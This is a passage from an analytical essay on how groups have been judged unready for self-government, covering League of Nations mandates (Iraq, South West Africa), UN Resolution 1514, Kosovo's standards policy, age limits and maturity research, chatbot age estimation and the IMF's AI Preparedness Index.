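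3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
4. enough money for the normal needs of government;
5. laws and courts that would give "equal and regular justice to all".

The new state also had to promise to protect minorities and religious missions, respect certain legal privileges of foreigners, and honour debts the mandatory power had taken on.

All five conditions concern institutions. An inspector could check them without measuring literacy in Iraq, and none required an election. Count de Penha Garcia, the Portuguese member who prepared a report on the question, had also wanted to examine "the social and moral state of the population". The list did not include this, but the Commission did say that observers should watch a territory long enough to conclude that its "spirit of civic responsibility" had progressed far enough.

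Testing institutions was an improvement on judging character, because a government can build courts in ten years and an inspector can visit them to see whether they work. The conditions were also fairly modest. Lord Lugard, a former governor of Nigeria, thought a new state should be allowed a prop to lean on before it tried to walk. He pointed out that many small states depended on allies for their defence, yet nobody denied that they stood alone. Belgium, for example, had governed itself for more than eighty years before 1914 and still needed other countries to get its territory back.

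### Whether an able minority could go first

Lugard also raised a version of the objection that groups are heterogeneous. He asked the Commission whether "the inhabitants" who had to be able to stand alone meant everybody. He also asked whether, if only one community in a territory was ready, the League could free that community and keep the mandate for the others.

Martial Merlin, who had governed French colonies in Africa and Asia, thought the League could not give independence to one part of a population and refuse it to the rest. Every country had an educated elite and less educated people in the mountains, he said, and separating them would create a patchwork, even within towns, and then anarchy.

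The Swiss member, William Rappard, replied that ignoring a difficulty would not remove it. He considered South West Africa's tens of thousands of white people capable of self-government and its hundreds of thousands of black people in need of tutelage. If a capable minority was enough to make a territory ready, ending the mandate would put everyone else under that minority's rule. D. F. W. Van Rees, the Dutch vice-chairman, recalled that South Africa's representative had suggested that white settlement would soon make the territory fit to govern itself. Several members had answered that Article 22 was about the native peoples, and that a ruler could not make a territory ready by moving Europeans into it.

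The Commission decided that its conditions "must apply to the whole of the territory and its population". Lugard suggested in his own note that a small, able community could have local or municipal autonomy in the meantime.

This answers the objection better than most replies that colonial rulers gave. On this view, independence can't be granted to only part of a population, but some people are ready before others, and they are offered the powers that can be handed over separately. The answer also shows who may gain when competence is the only test. The able minority that the members had in mind was white, and by Rappard's reasoning the black majority needed protection from that minority's early release.

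But Rappard took the settlers' fitness for granted. Nobody asked whether people who meant to rule a disfranchised majority could provide equal justice to all, or whether any black South West Africans were as capable as the settlers. Keeping the mandate did not protect the majority for long either. South Africa later extended apartheid to the territory and stayed until 1990.

### How Iraq passed

Sir Francis Humphrys, the British high commissioner in Baghdad, presented Iraq's case in June 1931. Iraq had a king, a parliament that had passed 137 bills in its last session, and an army of about 10,000. The Commission had no investigators of its own, and its chairman reminded members that the mandatory power was their only source of information.

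Pierre Orts, the Belgian member of the Commission, said it could confirm that Iraq had the machinery of a state, but not that Iraq had the public spirit to make the machinery work. He worried mainly about minorities such as the Kurds and the Assyrians, who were Christians, and asked whether Britain would take responsibility. Humphrys answered that if Iraq proved unworthy, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". Orts said he was completely satisfied.

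Rappard was harder to satisfy. Humphrys had said that in thirty years' experience of Muslim countries he had never found as much tolerance as in Iraq, and that Assyrian refugees would hardly keep arriving if they expected persecution. Rappard suggested that they might be coming for British protection, or because Turkey was worse. Another time he asked why Iraq needed more British judges if it could stand alone. Humphrys thought the question unfair, because foreigners were giving up their old legal privileges and needed a transitional period.

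Kurdish leaders had petitioned for autonomy or a state of their own, but Britain denied that they spoke for most Kurds. Rappard, who had to report on the petitions, complained of a "jungle of assertions, denials and explanations" and said that without an impartial investigation the Commission was bound to accept Britain's assurances. He added that the Kurdish question was still real.

The Commission discussed Iraq again that autumn, and the minutes published by the League of Nations (1931) show that it considered the conditions one by one, starting with settled government. It approved Iraq's release subject to guarantees for minorities, as JTA's *Iraq Independence Approved by League of Nations Mandates Commission* reported at the time. Iraq joined the League on 3 October 1932.

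In August 1933 Iraqi soldiers and tribesmen killed hundreds of Assyrians, many of them in the village of Simele. The general in command, Bakr Sidqi, overthrew the government three years later. Britain had accepted moral responsibility for Iraq, but nobody had specified what Britain would have to do if Iraq failed, and it did very little.

Iraq probably did not meet the fifth condition, equal justice, in 1932. That was not a reason for Britain to stay, because Britain had controlled the country since the war without bringing about equal justice, and its aircraft had bombed Kurdish villages. Britain was also not neutral about whether Iraq was ready, since it wanted to spend less there and a 1930 treaty let it keep its air bases.

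When a people became independent depended heavily on the power that held the mandate. Syria was in the same class as Iraq, but France was in no hurry to recommend it for independence and left only in 1946, fourteen years after Iraq became independent. Differences between the two countries' courts or finances can hardly explain that gap. Van Rees had written that the League, not the inhabitants, should decide whether they were capable of self-government. In practice, as Lugard noted, the Council would never act except at the mandatory's request, so a people could meet all five conditions and still remain under mandate.

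### Abolishing the test in 1960

After the Second World War the UN took over most of the remaining mandates, and its Charter still referred to peoples' "varying stages of advancement". Sixteen African states joined the UN in 1960, and that September the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, asked the General Assembly for a declaration against colonialism. According to *United Nations General Assembly Resolution 1514*, an account of the proceedings, more than 70 delegations spoke in a debate from 28 November to 14 December.

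Forty-three Asian and African countries put forward their own, less combative draft. The Assembly adopted it as Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none. Nine countries abstained: Australia, Belgium, Britain, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain and the United States. President Eisenhower had told the American delegation to abstain after the British prime minister appealed to him, but one of its members, Zelma George, stood and joined the applause.

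"Inadequacy of political, economic, social or educational preparedness", the Assembly declared in paragraph 3, "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence."

Supporters argued that colonial powers were judging their own case. These powers had decided how many schools to build, and now cited the lack of educated people as a reason to stay. Many supporters also thought, as Naoroji and Hu Shi had, that a people learns to govern by governing. Governments that still held colonies replied that they had a duty to prepare their colonies for independence, and that leaving too early would harm the people it was supposed to free.

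Everyone in the hall knew they meant the Belgian Congo, which had become independent on 30 June with fewer than thirty university graduates and no African officers in its army. The soldiers mutinied within a week. Belgian troops returned, and with Belgian help the mining province of Katanga declared itself a separate state. On 1 December, in the first week of the debate, soldiers captured Patrice Lumumba, whom the army had removed from power. His enemies shot him the following month.

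The Congo is good evidence that preparation matters, but it gives little support for keeping the same guardian in charge, because Belgium had ruled for 52 years and trained almost nobody to replace its officials. Much of the violence came from the mutiny and foreign meddling, and more graduates would not have prevented all of it.

The word "pretext" left a gap, because an official could honestly say that unpreparedness was his actual reason. The Assembly largely closed the gap in paragraph 5, which called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to the peoples of the remaining colonies "without any conditions or reservations". This dropped competence as a condition without claiming that every people was competent, so evidence that a colony had few graduates could not refute the Assembly's position.

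The next day, though, the Assembly again made readiness a condition, this time for only one way of ending colonial status. Resolution 1541 allowed a colony to merge with an independent state, but only once it had reached an "advanced stage of self-government", so that its people could make a responsible choice. The Assembly therefore required readiness for a merger but not for independence. A merger is hard to undo, and the country that gains the territory is often the one that has been running it, so there is good reason to check that the people understood what they were agreeing to.

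The Assembly also kept a restriction, in paragraph 6, against breaking up the territory of an existing country. The right therefore generally belonged to a colony as a whole, within borders that Europeans had usually drawn, and did not extend to the Kurds.

### Standards before status

Kosovo was a province of Serbia in which most people were ethnic Albanians. In 1999, after Serbian forces had driven hundreds of thousands of them from their homes and NATO had bombed Serbia for 78 days, the Security Council put the province under a UN mission, UNMIK. The Council left open whether Kosovo would become independent. In April 2002 the head of the mission, the German diplomat Michael Steiner, announced that Kosovo would have to meet standards before anyone discussed its status.

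There were eight, according to UNMIK's *Standards*:

1. functioning democratic institutions;
2. the rule of law;
3. freedom of movement;
4. the return of refugees, and the rights of communities;
5. the economy;
6. property rights, including cultural heritage;
7. dialogue between Pristina, Kosovo's capital, and the Serbian government in Belgrade;
8. the Kosovo Protection Corps, a civil emergency service that employed many former guerrillas.

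By December 2003 UNMIK had divided these into 109 goals, and a detailed plan for carrying them out followed. UNMIK assessed progress itself and reported to the Security Council every few months. Talks on status could begin if a review in mid-2005 was favourable, but nobody specified how many of the goals had to be met.

Kosovo's elected leaders did not control much of what UNMIK was grading. UNMIK had kept the final say over the police and the courts, and Belgrade could refuse to talk. The figure for Serb returns would be low if families stayed away, whether out of fear or because they had found work in Serbia. Kosovo's leaders had much the same complaint as the one against China's Nationalists, who had made counties wait for a census that only officials could finish.

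The policy still had a serious case behind it. Most Albanians wanted independence more than anything else the UN could offer, so making it conditional gave them a reason to treat Serbs decently, and that reason would be weaker once they had it. The standards also dealt largely with the safety of people who did not want the new state. Asking a people how it will treat the minority it is about to govern is different from telling it that it cannot run its own affairs. Ambedkar had asked caste Hindus the same question without wanting the British to stay.

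Critics thought the policy was mainly a way to delay. *Pitting Democratic Standards against Sovereign Rights*, an early article, called it a "de facto mechanism" for postponing the question of status and warned of a backlash against the international presence, though Albanian politicians had not yet seriously contested it.

### Why the UN gave up the standards

On 17 and 18 March 2004, after reports that Serbs had caused the drowning of three Albanian boys, crowds attacked Serbs and other minorities across Kosovo. Nineteen people died. The European Stability Initiative's *The Lausanne Principle* describes how the rioters drove out the few Serbs left in the large towns, burned villages that refugees had returned to and fought NATO troops in the streets. Those troops had abandoned churches they were supposed to guard.

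By one estimate, 51,000 people took part in the riots, out of a population of about two million, so more than 97% did not. Someone who had hidden a Serb neighbour would have found it strange to be told she was not ready for independence. But the riots were relevant to a collective test, because a government has to be able to protect people from a violent 3%. Kosovo's institutions could not do this, and neither could the UN or NATO, which had far more power there.

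After the violence, the UN began to drop the standards instead of enforcing them more strictly. The Norwegian diplomat Kai Eide, whom the UN secretary-general had asked for a report, traced the violence partly to the frustration of the Albanian majority. Mitic (2004) reported that Eide wanted the UN to revise the policy, hand over powers faster and prepare for status talks that autumn, while also rebuilding Serb homes and improving security. An article published by NATO (2004) made similar recommendations and also called for the UN to punish local officials who obstructed its work. It said that the policy had lost credibility, and that efforts to build local capacity had been sporadic and had achieved little except in the police.

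In a second report in October 2005, Eide found that Kosovo had met the standards only unevenly and that few Serbs had come back. He recommended starting the talks anyway because he did not expect waiting to bring much more progress, and the Security Council agreed. Kosovo declared independence in February 2008, but Serbia still regards it as one of its provinces.

Serbian politicians complained that the UN had rewarded a riot. They had a point, since the date of the talks moved forward after the violence, not after Kosovo's grades improved. Knoll criticises the policy from the other direction, arguing that it rested on a "naive denial" of how much statehood still mattered, and that it froze the conflict and made everyone less secure. This seems right about at least one of the standards, the economic one. Investors were reluctant to lend to a place whose sovereignty was unsettled, so Kosovo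 could not fix its economy until its status was decided, but the policy was to delay that decision until the economy improved.

### Whether the right depends on performance

Philosophers disagree about whether a people can lose its claim to self-government by governing itself badly. Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman, in *A Liberal Theory of International Justice* (2009), hold that a group has a right to govern itself if it is willing and able to do what a legitimate state does, mainly protect its own members' human rights and respect everyone else's. On their view, Quebec could leave Canada even if it had suffered no injustice, provided that both states would go on protecting people's rights.

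On this view, a society that really cannot protect rights has no right to independence yet. But its failure does not give its current ruler the right to govern it, because the ruler must pass the same test of protecting rights. The colonial government of the Belgian Congo, whose officials could flog Africans, would have failed, as would Serbia in Kosovo in 1999. The theory also applies to existing states, which the League and the UN never reassessed. A country that joined the UN in 1945 could collapse into civil war and keep its seat.

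It is hard to show that a group is able to govern itself. A colony has no record of running courts or an army if foreigners have always run them, and the ruling power can keep it from gaining that experience. Altman and Wellman's supporters could reply that we should ask what the group could do if its ruler stopped interfering. That is the right question, but answering it again requires a prediction, and colonial officials made many such predictions.

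Anna Stilz, in *Territorial Sovereignty* (2019) and earlier articles, starts from the relation between people and their institutions. Suppose that after 1945 the United States had annexed its zone of Germany and governed it well, with full rights and votes for the inhabitants. Altman and Wellman would object that this overrides a group able to govern itself. Stilz objects that each German has an interest in living under institutions they can regard as their own doing, and annexation would take those away. A foreign government cannot satisfy this interest by governing well, and people still have it when their own institutions perform badly.

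Stilz does hold that a government has no claim to be left alone if it fails to secure basic rights, such as physical safety. Margaret Moore, who defends a related view in *A Political Theory of Territory* (2015), also requires that a group be able to sustain political institutions. So both sides think competence matters, and they disagree mainly about what follows when a group lacks it. For Altman and Wellman, such a group does not have the right. For Stilz, its members still have a claim that limits what outsiders may do. Outsiders may step in to restore basic rights, but they must aim to let the people rebuild its own institutions and then leave.

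In Kosovo, Stilz's view would allow the UN to delay independence to keep Serbs alive and in their homes, but not because of the economy, since a people has the right to manage its own economy badly. On her view, the shopkeeper in Pristina could also complain that the delay set back an interest of her own, although her neighbours' safety might outweigh it. On Altman and Wellman's view, the right to independence belongs to the group, so if the group did not qualify, nobody wronged the shopkeeper by making her wait.

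But the same reasoning supports the Serbs of northern Kosovo, who do not regard the institutions in Pristina as theirs, and it would have supported the Kurds in 1931. If every such group may leave, the process has no obvious end. If some may not, somebody has to protect those who stay against their will, and the government's performance matters a great deal to them. In 2007 the UN's mediator, the former Finnish president Martti Ahtisaari, proposed that protecting minorities no longer be a precondition for Kosovo to govern itself, but a requirement on how it did so. Kosovo would become independent at once, reserve seats in parliament for Serbs and other minorities, let them block changes to certain laws, and accept foreign supervision for a time. Russia kept the Security Council from endorsing the plan, but Kosovo adopted most of it, and the supervision ended in 2012.

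## Age limits: an accepted judgment about a whole group

The governments that declared in 1960 that no colony had to prove itself ready for independence still denied children in their own countries the vote. They treated children as unready without assessing them individually. Few people object to this, although some sixteen-year-olds make better decisions than many adults do.

An age limit is a blanket rule that treats some competent people as incompetent, just as a decree about Indians did. If the group-heterogeneity objection shows that the decree was wrong, it seems to show that age limits are wrong too, unless some feature of age limits justifies them. A defender of empire could then ask whether rule over a "backward" people has the same feature. Mill assumed that it did when he classed such peoples with children.

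### When people grow up

Icenogle, Steinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Adolescents’ Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity*, recruited 5,404 people aged 10 to 30 in China, Colombia, Cyprus, India, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. Each person spent two hours on computerised tests and questionnaires. The researchers measured cognitive capacity with tasks such as repeating strings of digits backwards and producing as many words as possible in a minute. They measured psychosocial maturity by how far people resisted their friends' influence, whether they would wait for a larger reward, how quickly they stopped playing losing decks of cards, and how long they paused before starting a puzzle. They expected cognitive capacity to matter most for calm decisions, and psychosocial maturity for decisions under pressure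 or temptation.

In the whole sample, cognitive capacity rose steeply until about 16 and changed little afterwards, while psychosocial maturity was still rising at 30. The cognitive pattern was similar in every country except Jordan, but the psychosocial pattern varied much more. Psychosocial maturity levelled off during people's twenties in the United States, declined after the mid-twenties in Colombia, and had no significant relation to age in Jordan or Kenya.

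Age accounted for only about 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. If scores at every age follow a bell curve of the same width, a randomly chosen 16-year-old would outscore a randomly chosen 26-year-old about 35% of the time. Some of this overlap is noise, since a person's score on a card game varies from one attempt to the next, but it would take a lot of noise to explain all of it.

The study is limited because the researchers recruited volunteers in cities through flyers and newspaper advertisements, and compared different people at each age instead of following the same people as they grew up.

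A newer and larger study puts cognitive maturity somewhat later. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four American datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35, some of them tested repeatedly. It used 23 measures of executive function, the abilities people use to plan, hold information in mind and suppress impulses. Performance improved quickly from 10 to 15 and slightly from 15 to 18, and reached adult levels between 18 and 20. These results do not flatly contradict the eleven-country study, because many of the tasks were different and also measured speed. The newer study did not test psychosocial maturity. Still, a legislator who wants psychologists to supply a voting age could get 16 from one group and 18 or more from another.

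In 1866 John Crawfurd said that Indian students fell behind at eighteen and never caught up. In the eleven-country study by Icenogle and colleagues, the Indian participants' cognitive capacity rose through childhood and then rose again slightly towards 30. The late rise may come partly from the type of curve the researchers fitted, and they did not set out to rank countries. Still, their results do not support the idea that any of the populations they tested stops developing in its teens.

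### Where the law draws its lines

Icenogle and colleagues think that science should inform age limits without dictating them. They suggest 16 for decisions that people can make without time pressure, strong emotion or coercion, and 18 or later for the rest.

Medical law already combines age limits with individual tests. According to *AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine*, the usual age for consenting to treatment is 16 in England, Wales and Scotland, 18 in much of the United States and 21 in Singapore. Singaporeans surely do not mature five years later than Scots, so these ages must reflect custom as well as evidence. Younger patients in England may still consent if a doctor finds that they understand the treatment well enough. Lawyers call this Gillick competence, after a 1985 House of Lords case. The age limit therefore settles most cases without an individual assessment, and a fourteen-year-old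 who thinks she is mature enough to consent can ask a doctor to assess her.

Voting has no such exception, but the British government wants to lower the voting age from 18 to 16 for all UK elections. Scotland and Wales already let sixteen-year-olds vote for their own parliaments. The House of Commons passed the government's bill on 2 September 2026, according to Ayes and Noes' *Representation of the People Bill* (2026). The House of Lords was still debating it in committee on 24 November, as the campaign group BOVF reported in *Overseas voting debated in the House of Lords* (2026).

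The UK Government's *Votes at 16* (2026) argues that today's decisions will affect young people for their whole lives, and that people who start voting young will keep voting. It cites no evidence about maturity. The argument about lifelong effects would apply even more strongly to a six-year-old, who will live with the decisions longer, so the government must also be assuming that sixteen-year-olds are competent enough to vote. Two members of the Lords proposed 17 instead to "probe why 16 has been chosen", according to the list of amendments in the UK Parliament's *Representation of the People Bill* (2026).

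The Conservative opposition called the change inconsistent, because sixteen-year-olds will still not be able to stand for election, marry, or buy alcohol or lottery tickets, as Dawn reported in *UK to lower voting age to 16 in general elections*. Parliament had recently raised the age for buying lottery tickets, and the age for marrying in England and Wales, from 16 to 18. Raising those ages can be consistent with lowering the voting age, since a family can push a girl into marriage, but she votes in secret. It is harder to explain why someone fit to choose a member of Parliament may not be a candidate. Mill's argument for admitting women to public office applies here too, since voters can reject a sixteen-year-old who is not up to the job.

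Opponents have also accused the government of "gerrymandering the franchise", as Llewelyn (2026) reports in *UK Government accused of gerrymandering over plans to lower voting age to 16*. Younger voters tend to lean left, so the governing Labour Party may gain from their votes. Whoever sets an age limit can still act out of self-interest, but the limit is a single public decision that opponents can attack and a later parliament can reverse, whereas an official who examines people one by one can favour his friends without anyone noticing.

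### Chatbots that estimate a user's age

AI companies have been tightening their age limits. In November 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people talk with invented characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations. Parents had sued the company over the suicides of teenagers who used it. In January 2026 OpenAI began estimating the ages of ChatGPT users from signals such as a user's stated age and the times of day the account is active. It applies stricter settings to anyone who seems to be under 18, and adults it misjudges can verify their age with a selfie. In October 2025 the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed banning AI companions for minors.

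Age estimation examines individuals only to assign them to an age group. If the estimates are right, a sensible sixteen-year-old gets the restricted version of a service and a reckless forty-year-old gets the full one. Errors in estimating age add to the errors that already come from using an age limit to judge maturity. Suppose that 100 of a service's 1,000 users are minors, and that it classifies 90% of minors and 90% of adults correctly. It would restrict 90 minors and 90 adults, so half of the restricted users would be adults.

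An adult mistaken for a child loses some privacy and a few minutes sending in a photograph, while a vulnerable child mistaken for an adult could come to serious harm. A company can therefore reasonably accept many mistakes of the first kind to avoid a few of the second. It should then make the first kind easy to correct, since those adults are being inconvenienced to keep children safe.

*AI-assisted consent in paediatric medicine* proposes a more generous rule for patients aged 16 and 17. They could consent for themselves to using a language model that helps them understand a treatment, and they would decide whether their parents could use it too. The model would treat them as capable and give them the information it would give an adult.

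### What a blanket rule costs

A simple calculation shows when an age limit makes sense. Suppose that 30% of a group are competent to make some decision, and that restricting a competent person does 1 unit of harm, as does leaving an incompetent one unrestricted. Restricting everybody then does an average of 0.30 units of harm per person, and restricting nobody does 0.70. A test that is wrong 10% of the time does 0.10 through its errors. If running it adds a burden equal to 0.05, the total is 0.15, half that of restricting everybody.

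In general, let *p* be the share of the group who are competent, *R* the cost of wrongly restricting someone, *F* the cost of wrongly leaving someone free, *e* the test's error rate and *t* its price. The costs per person are then:

- restrict everyone: *pR*
- restrict nobody: (1 − *p*)*F*
- test everyone: *e*[*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*] + *t*

Each row of the table changes one figure and leaves the others as they were.

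| Invented example | Restrict everyone | Restrict nobody | Test everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Only 5% are competent | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| 95% are competent | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| The test is wrong 30% of the time | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| The test costs 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| Wrongly leaving someone free costs 10 | 0.30 | 7.00 | 0.78 |
| Wrongly restricting someone costs 5 | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.27 |

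With the original figures, testing is the best policy when between 15% and 85% of the group are competent. Hardly any seven-year-olds can manage a mortgage, so nobody tests them. Most adults can decide about their own medical treatment, so doctors in England test only those whose capacity is in doubt. Teenagers are often in between, where individual assessment is most useful.

A colonial official would have pointed to the row in which wrongly leaving someone free does ten times as much harm, and argued that if freeing people too early leads to massacre, it is safer to restrict everyone. This reasoning is valid, and people accept it for restrictions on explosives, but it depends entirely on the official's estimate of the danger.

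The calculation also depends on how long the restriction lasts. A sixteen-year-old who may not vote until 18 has two years to wait. Suppose either kind of mistake causes a loss of 1 unit if it lasts two years, and 20 units if it lasts through forty years of adult life. A test that added a burden of 0.25 was not worth running for the two-year restriction. For the forty-year one, the loss per person is 6.00 if everyone is restricted, 14.00 if nobody is, and 2.25 with testing. Officials run the test once, but the person they would have misjudged benefits for decades. The burden of testing can therefore justify making a boy wait two years without justifying a rule that excludes a merchant for life.

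### What the sum leaves out

This calculation assumes that the guardian makes no mistakes. Parents make many, but most love their children and know them well. Suppose a guardian fails half of the incompetent people he should protect, and each failure does 1 unit of harm. The blanket rule then does 0.65 units of harm instead of 0.30. If he fails more than four in seven of them, the rule does more harm than leaving everyone alone. Mill's account of how little English officials understood India suggests that the failure rate could be high.

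Judging a whole group also requires an estimate of how many of its members are competent. For teenagers, psychologists with no stake in the answer have tested thousands of people in many countries. Colonial rulers usually guessed how many of their subjects were competent, and they had an interest in keeping the estimate low.

A test may misjudge some groups more often than others. In *Consenting for themselves*, researchers asked young people and parents about an assessment that would let 13- to 15-year-olds consent to low-risk online research without a parent. Some parents worried that a child might fail because of poor memory or weak language skills even if her judgment was good. A test that is wrong about 10% of children overall could be wrong about 40% of those who speak another language at home, and those same children would keep failing similar tests. Examiners with something to gain,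 like those in the Congo and on American reservations, introduce further errors.

Restrictions can also keep *p* low by denying people the practice that Naoroji and Hu Shi thought whole nations needed. A fixed age limit does less of this damage because everyone eventually starts practising.

Testing individuals is not an option for a decision that a group must make as a whole, such as adopting a constitution. Either everyone is restricted or no one is, and the guardian's own mistakes matter even more.

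### Competent minors

Even if an age limit is easy to apply, it may be unfair to a teenager who can already choose well. In *Sailing Alone* (2012), the philosophers Joel Anderson and Rutger Claassen discuss Laura Dekker, a Dutch girl who announced at 13 that she would sail around the world by herself. A court put her under the supervision of child protection officials. She left the next year, after another court lifted the order, and finished the voyage at 16.

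Nobody would have stopped an equally skilled adult. Pedersen (2023), in *For the Greater Individual and Social Good*, credits Anderson and Claassen with the point that if the young sailor is as competent as the adult, a difference in competence cannot justify stopping only her. Without some other justification, stopping her may be wrongful age discrimination. This is the group-heterogeneity objection again, applied to a group that few people had thought to defend with it.

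Pedersen offers two justifications that do not depend on competence. One is that a young person usually has more years in which to enjoy the benefits of paternalism. Most people find paternalism easier to justify the more good it does for the person concerned. A head injury that causes permanent headaches is worse at 20 than at 70, because the younger victim will have headaches for decades longer. Making a young motorcyclist wear a helmet is therefore easier to justify than making an old one do so, even if both understand the risk perfectly.

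Pedersen recognises that this argument faces an objection, because rich people also tend to live longer. If a rich twenty-year-old can expect sixty more years and a poorer one forty, the argument gives a government more reason to protect the rich one. Pedersen's other justification gives priority to people who have had less good in their lives so far. Someone who risks her life at 20 has had fewer years than someone who does so at 70, so it is fairer to give her more protection. It is also fairer to give the poor more protection, which answers the objection.

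These are good reasons for some age-based rules, but they apply poorly to whole peoples. In 1900 Indians could expect to live about half as long as the English, so under the forward-looking argument Britain would have had more reason to protect the English from themselves than to protect Indians from themselves. The backward-looking argument is more useful to an empire, since its subjects are often poor. But it supports only measures that benefit them, such as a ban on a poisonous dye, and an Indian legislature could have passed that ban as easily as a viceroy.

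### One at a time or all together

Some philosophers think that a blanket rule insults people by ignoring what each of them can do. Jonathan Quong argues that a friend who pays you to visit a nature park at least knows you, while a government that subsidises the visit treats everyone as unable to appreciate nature unaided. Turner (2024), in *Paternalism at a Distance*, replies that it is more insulting to be singled out. He imagines a stranger who puts free park tickets through letterboxes at random because she thinks that people in general neglect nature. You would find this odd and give the ticket away. Most people would like it much less if she wrote that she knew them and had noticed that they in particular failed to appreciate nature.

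Turner's point partly explains the humiliation in the Congo, where officials inspected an applicant's kitchen. It also implies that age limits have an advantage over tests, because a boy who cannot buy beer at 17 has not failed at anything. But this advantage belongs mainly to laws that apply to everyone, such as seat belt laws, and Turner accepts that a rule aimed at a particular group tends not to have it.

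Turner considers a subsidy that sends city people to the countryside and country people to museums. If it lasts for years and changes when people move, they can see it as a response to where they live now. A single payment would label each of them as a city person or a country person. By that reasoning, age limits are among the least insulting group rules, because people move out of the group, whereas Behari Lal Gupta could not stop being Indian. Turner adds that this advantage disappears if citizens have reason to think their rulers look down on them, and colonial subjects often had reason to think so.

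Midtgaard and Pedersen (2024), in *Paternalistic Discrimination*, examine rules that restrict only some groups for their own good. They argue that such a rule is disrespectful even when it benefits the people it restricts, because it denies them a power over their own lives that others keep. They do not conclude that such rules are always wrong overall. When a society exposes groups to different risks, a government may have to choose between protecting people equally and respecting them equally.

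Hvid, Cecchini and Nielsen, in *So, the Moral Is*, discuss a teacher who tried to stop girls, but not boys, from sharing intimate pictures of themselves, because she wanted to protect the girls from unjustified social sanctions. If she says nothing, the girls may suffer more than the boys, but warning only the girls limits their choices because of other people's prejudice. Warning the whole class or punishing the people who shame the girls would treat girls and boys more equally.

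Age limits seem disrespectful in the same way, since they deny a competent sixteen-year-old a power that an equally competent adult has. The best reply is Norman Daniels's argument in *Am I My Parents' Keeper?* (1988) that a society that consistently treats the young one way and the old another eventually treats each person both ways. A girl who cannot vote at 16 will have as many years of voting as her neighbour, as long as they live equally long and the rule doesn't change. But an Indian under British rule usually could not vote for the parliament that ruled him even at 60.

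Benjamin Eidelson's *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015) gives a different account of what a blanket rule can get wrong. He argues that treating someone as an individual means giving reasonable weight to available evidence of how she has shaped her own life, and judging her likely choices in a way that respects her ability to make them for herself. Officials can do both while using statistics. This makes age limits easier to defend, because a sixteen-year-old has had little time to build a record that officials should consider. Gupta had eleven years of judgments behind him, and that evidence should largely displace evidence about his group. Laura Dekker's case is harder for defenders of age limits, because she had already sailed alone to England, and a court that considered only her age would have ignored the most relevant thing she had done.

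Frederick Schauer, in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), doubts that anyone can avoid generalising. Even an examiner who tests each person assumes that people with high scores are usually competent, though some are not. He is right that a test only replaces one generalisation with another, but a person can usually study for an exam and cannot change her ancestry.

### What peoples do not share with children

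Every adult was once a minor, so age limits spread their burdens over the whole population, and a person who loses something at 16 has usually gained from the same rules at six. Being Congolese, by contrast, is not a stage of life that people pass through before becoming Belgian. A people may change greatly over a century, but a competent merchant who has to wait for that change will die before it comes, and only his descendants will benefit.

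Childhood also ends on a date that no guardian controls. A father who thinks his daughter is immature cannot keep her from voting once she turns eighteen. The law can fix this date in advance because nearly all children mature on roughly the same schedule. Nobody has shown that peoples follow a similar schedule, with a society becoming able to run a parliament after a certain number of years.

A guardian could still have promised a date for ending its rule. In 1934 the United States Congress provided for the Philippines to become independent after a ten-year transition, and the country did so in July 1946, despite a Japanese occupation in between. When the United Nations put Somalia under Italian administration in 1950, it also set a limit of ten years, and Italy left on time. These dates kept each guardian from extending its rule whenever it found a new fault, as the Chinese Nationalists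 did after setting themselves a six-year limit. They did not prove that the people would be ready. A fixed date is probably the feature of age limits that rulers could most easily have copied, but few did. But people who are already competent still have to wait for the date, so it only limits the wrong done to them.

The adults who set age limits have lived under similar ones. They remember what they were like at 15, and most of them are glad that someone stopped them from doing something. They also make these rules for their own children, whom they have little reason to despise. No viceroy could remember being ruled in this way, although a Victorian could point out that Romans had once ruled Britain. Newly independent countries also rarely asked their former rulers to return, which is a reason to doubt that they felt the same gratitude about their supposed childhood.

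New technology weakens this last safeguard even for children. Legislators who vote on the age for buying beer were once too young to buy it, but those now deciding whether a fifteen-year-old may talk to a chatbot had no chatbots at that age. They cannot rely on memory to judge how much protection she needs or what she would lose by waiting.

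## Judging countries unready for advanced AI

Governments and AI companies now decide which countries may use the most capable AI models and buy the chips that run them. Other organisations grade countries on how ready they are for AI, and some people building AI doubt that humanity as a whole is mature enough for it. All of them judge large groups that include people who understand AI very well.

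In practice, the people who control countries' access to advanced AI pay little attention to readiness, and those who grade readiness have no power over access. Most countries that have lost access did so because somebody thought they were dangerous or might pass the technology to somebody dangerous.

### Scoring a country

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scored 174 economies on how prepared they were in 2023 to adopt AI. Its methodological note, *AI Preparedness Index (AIPI)*, lists 29 indicators in four groups: digital infrastructure, human capital and labour policy, innovation and economic integration, and regulation. The indicators include broadband subscriptions, years of schooling, tariffs and the reliability of the post. The IMF rescales each indicator *x* to between 0 and 1 with the formula (*x* − lowest) / (highest − lowest), using the lowest and highest values in any country.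 It averages the indicators in each group and then averages the four groups.

Under this method, each regulation indicator counts five times as much as each digital infrastructure indicator, because regulation has two indicators and infrastructure has ten. People's impressions of how well the law adapts to digital business affect the result far more than the share of the population that is online. A country's score can also fall when nothing has changed there. If 60 people in 100 use the internet, and the figures elsewhere run from 10 to 100, the country gets 0.56. If the worst-connected country then improves to 30, the first country's score falls to 0.43.

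The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Singapore scored 0.80 on the IMF's AI Preparedness Index and that Bangladesh scored 0.38, ranking 113th. The IMF advises against using the index to rank countries, because several of its indicators are based on opinions.

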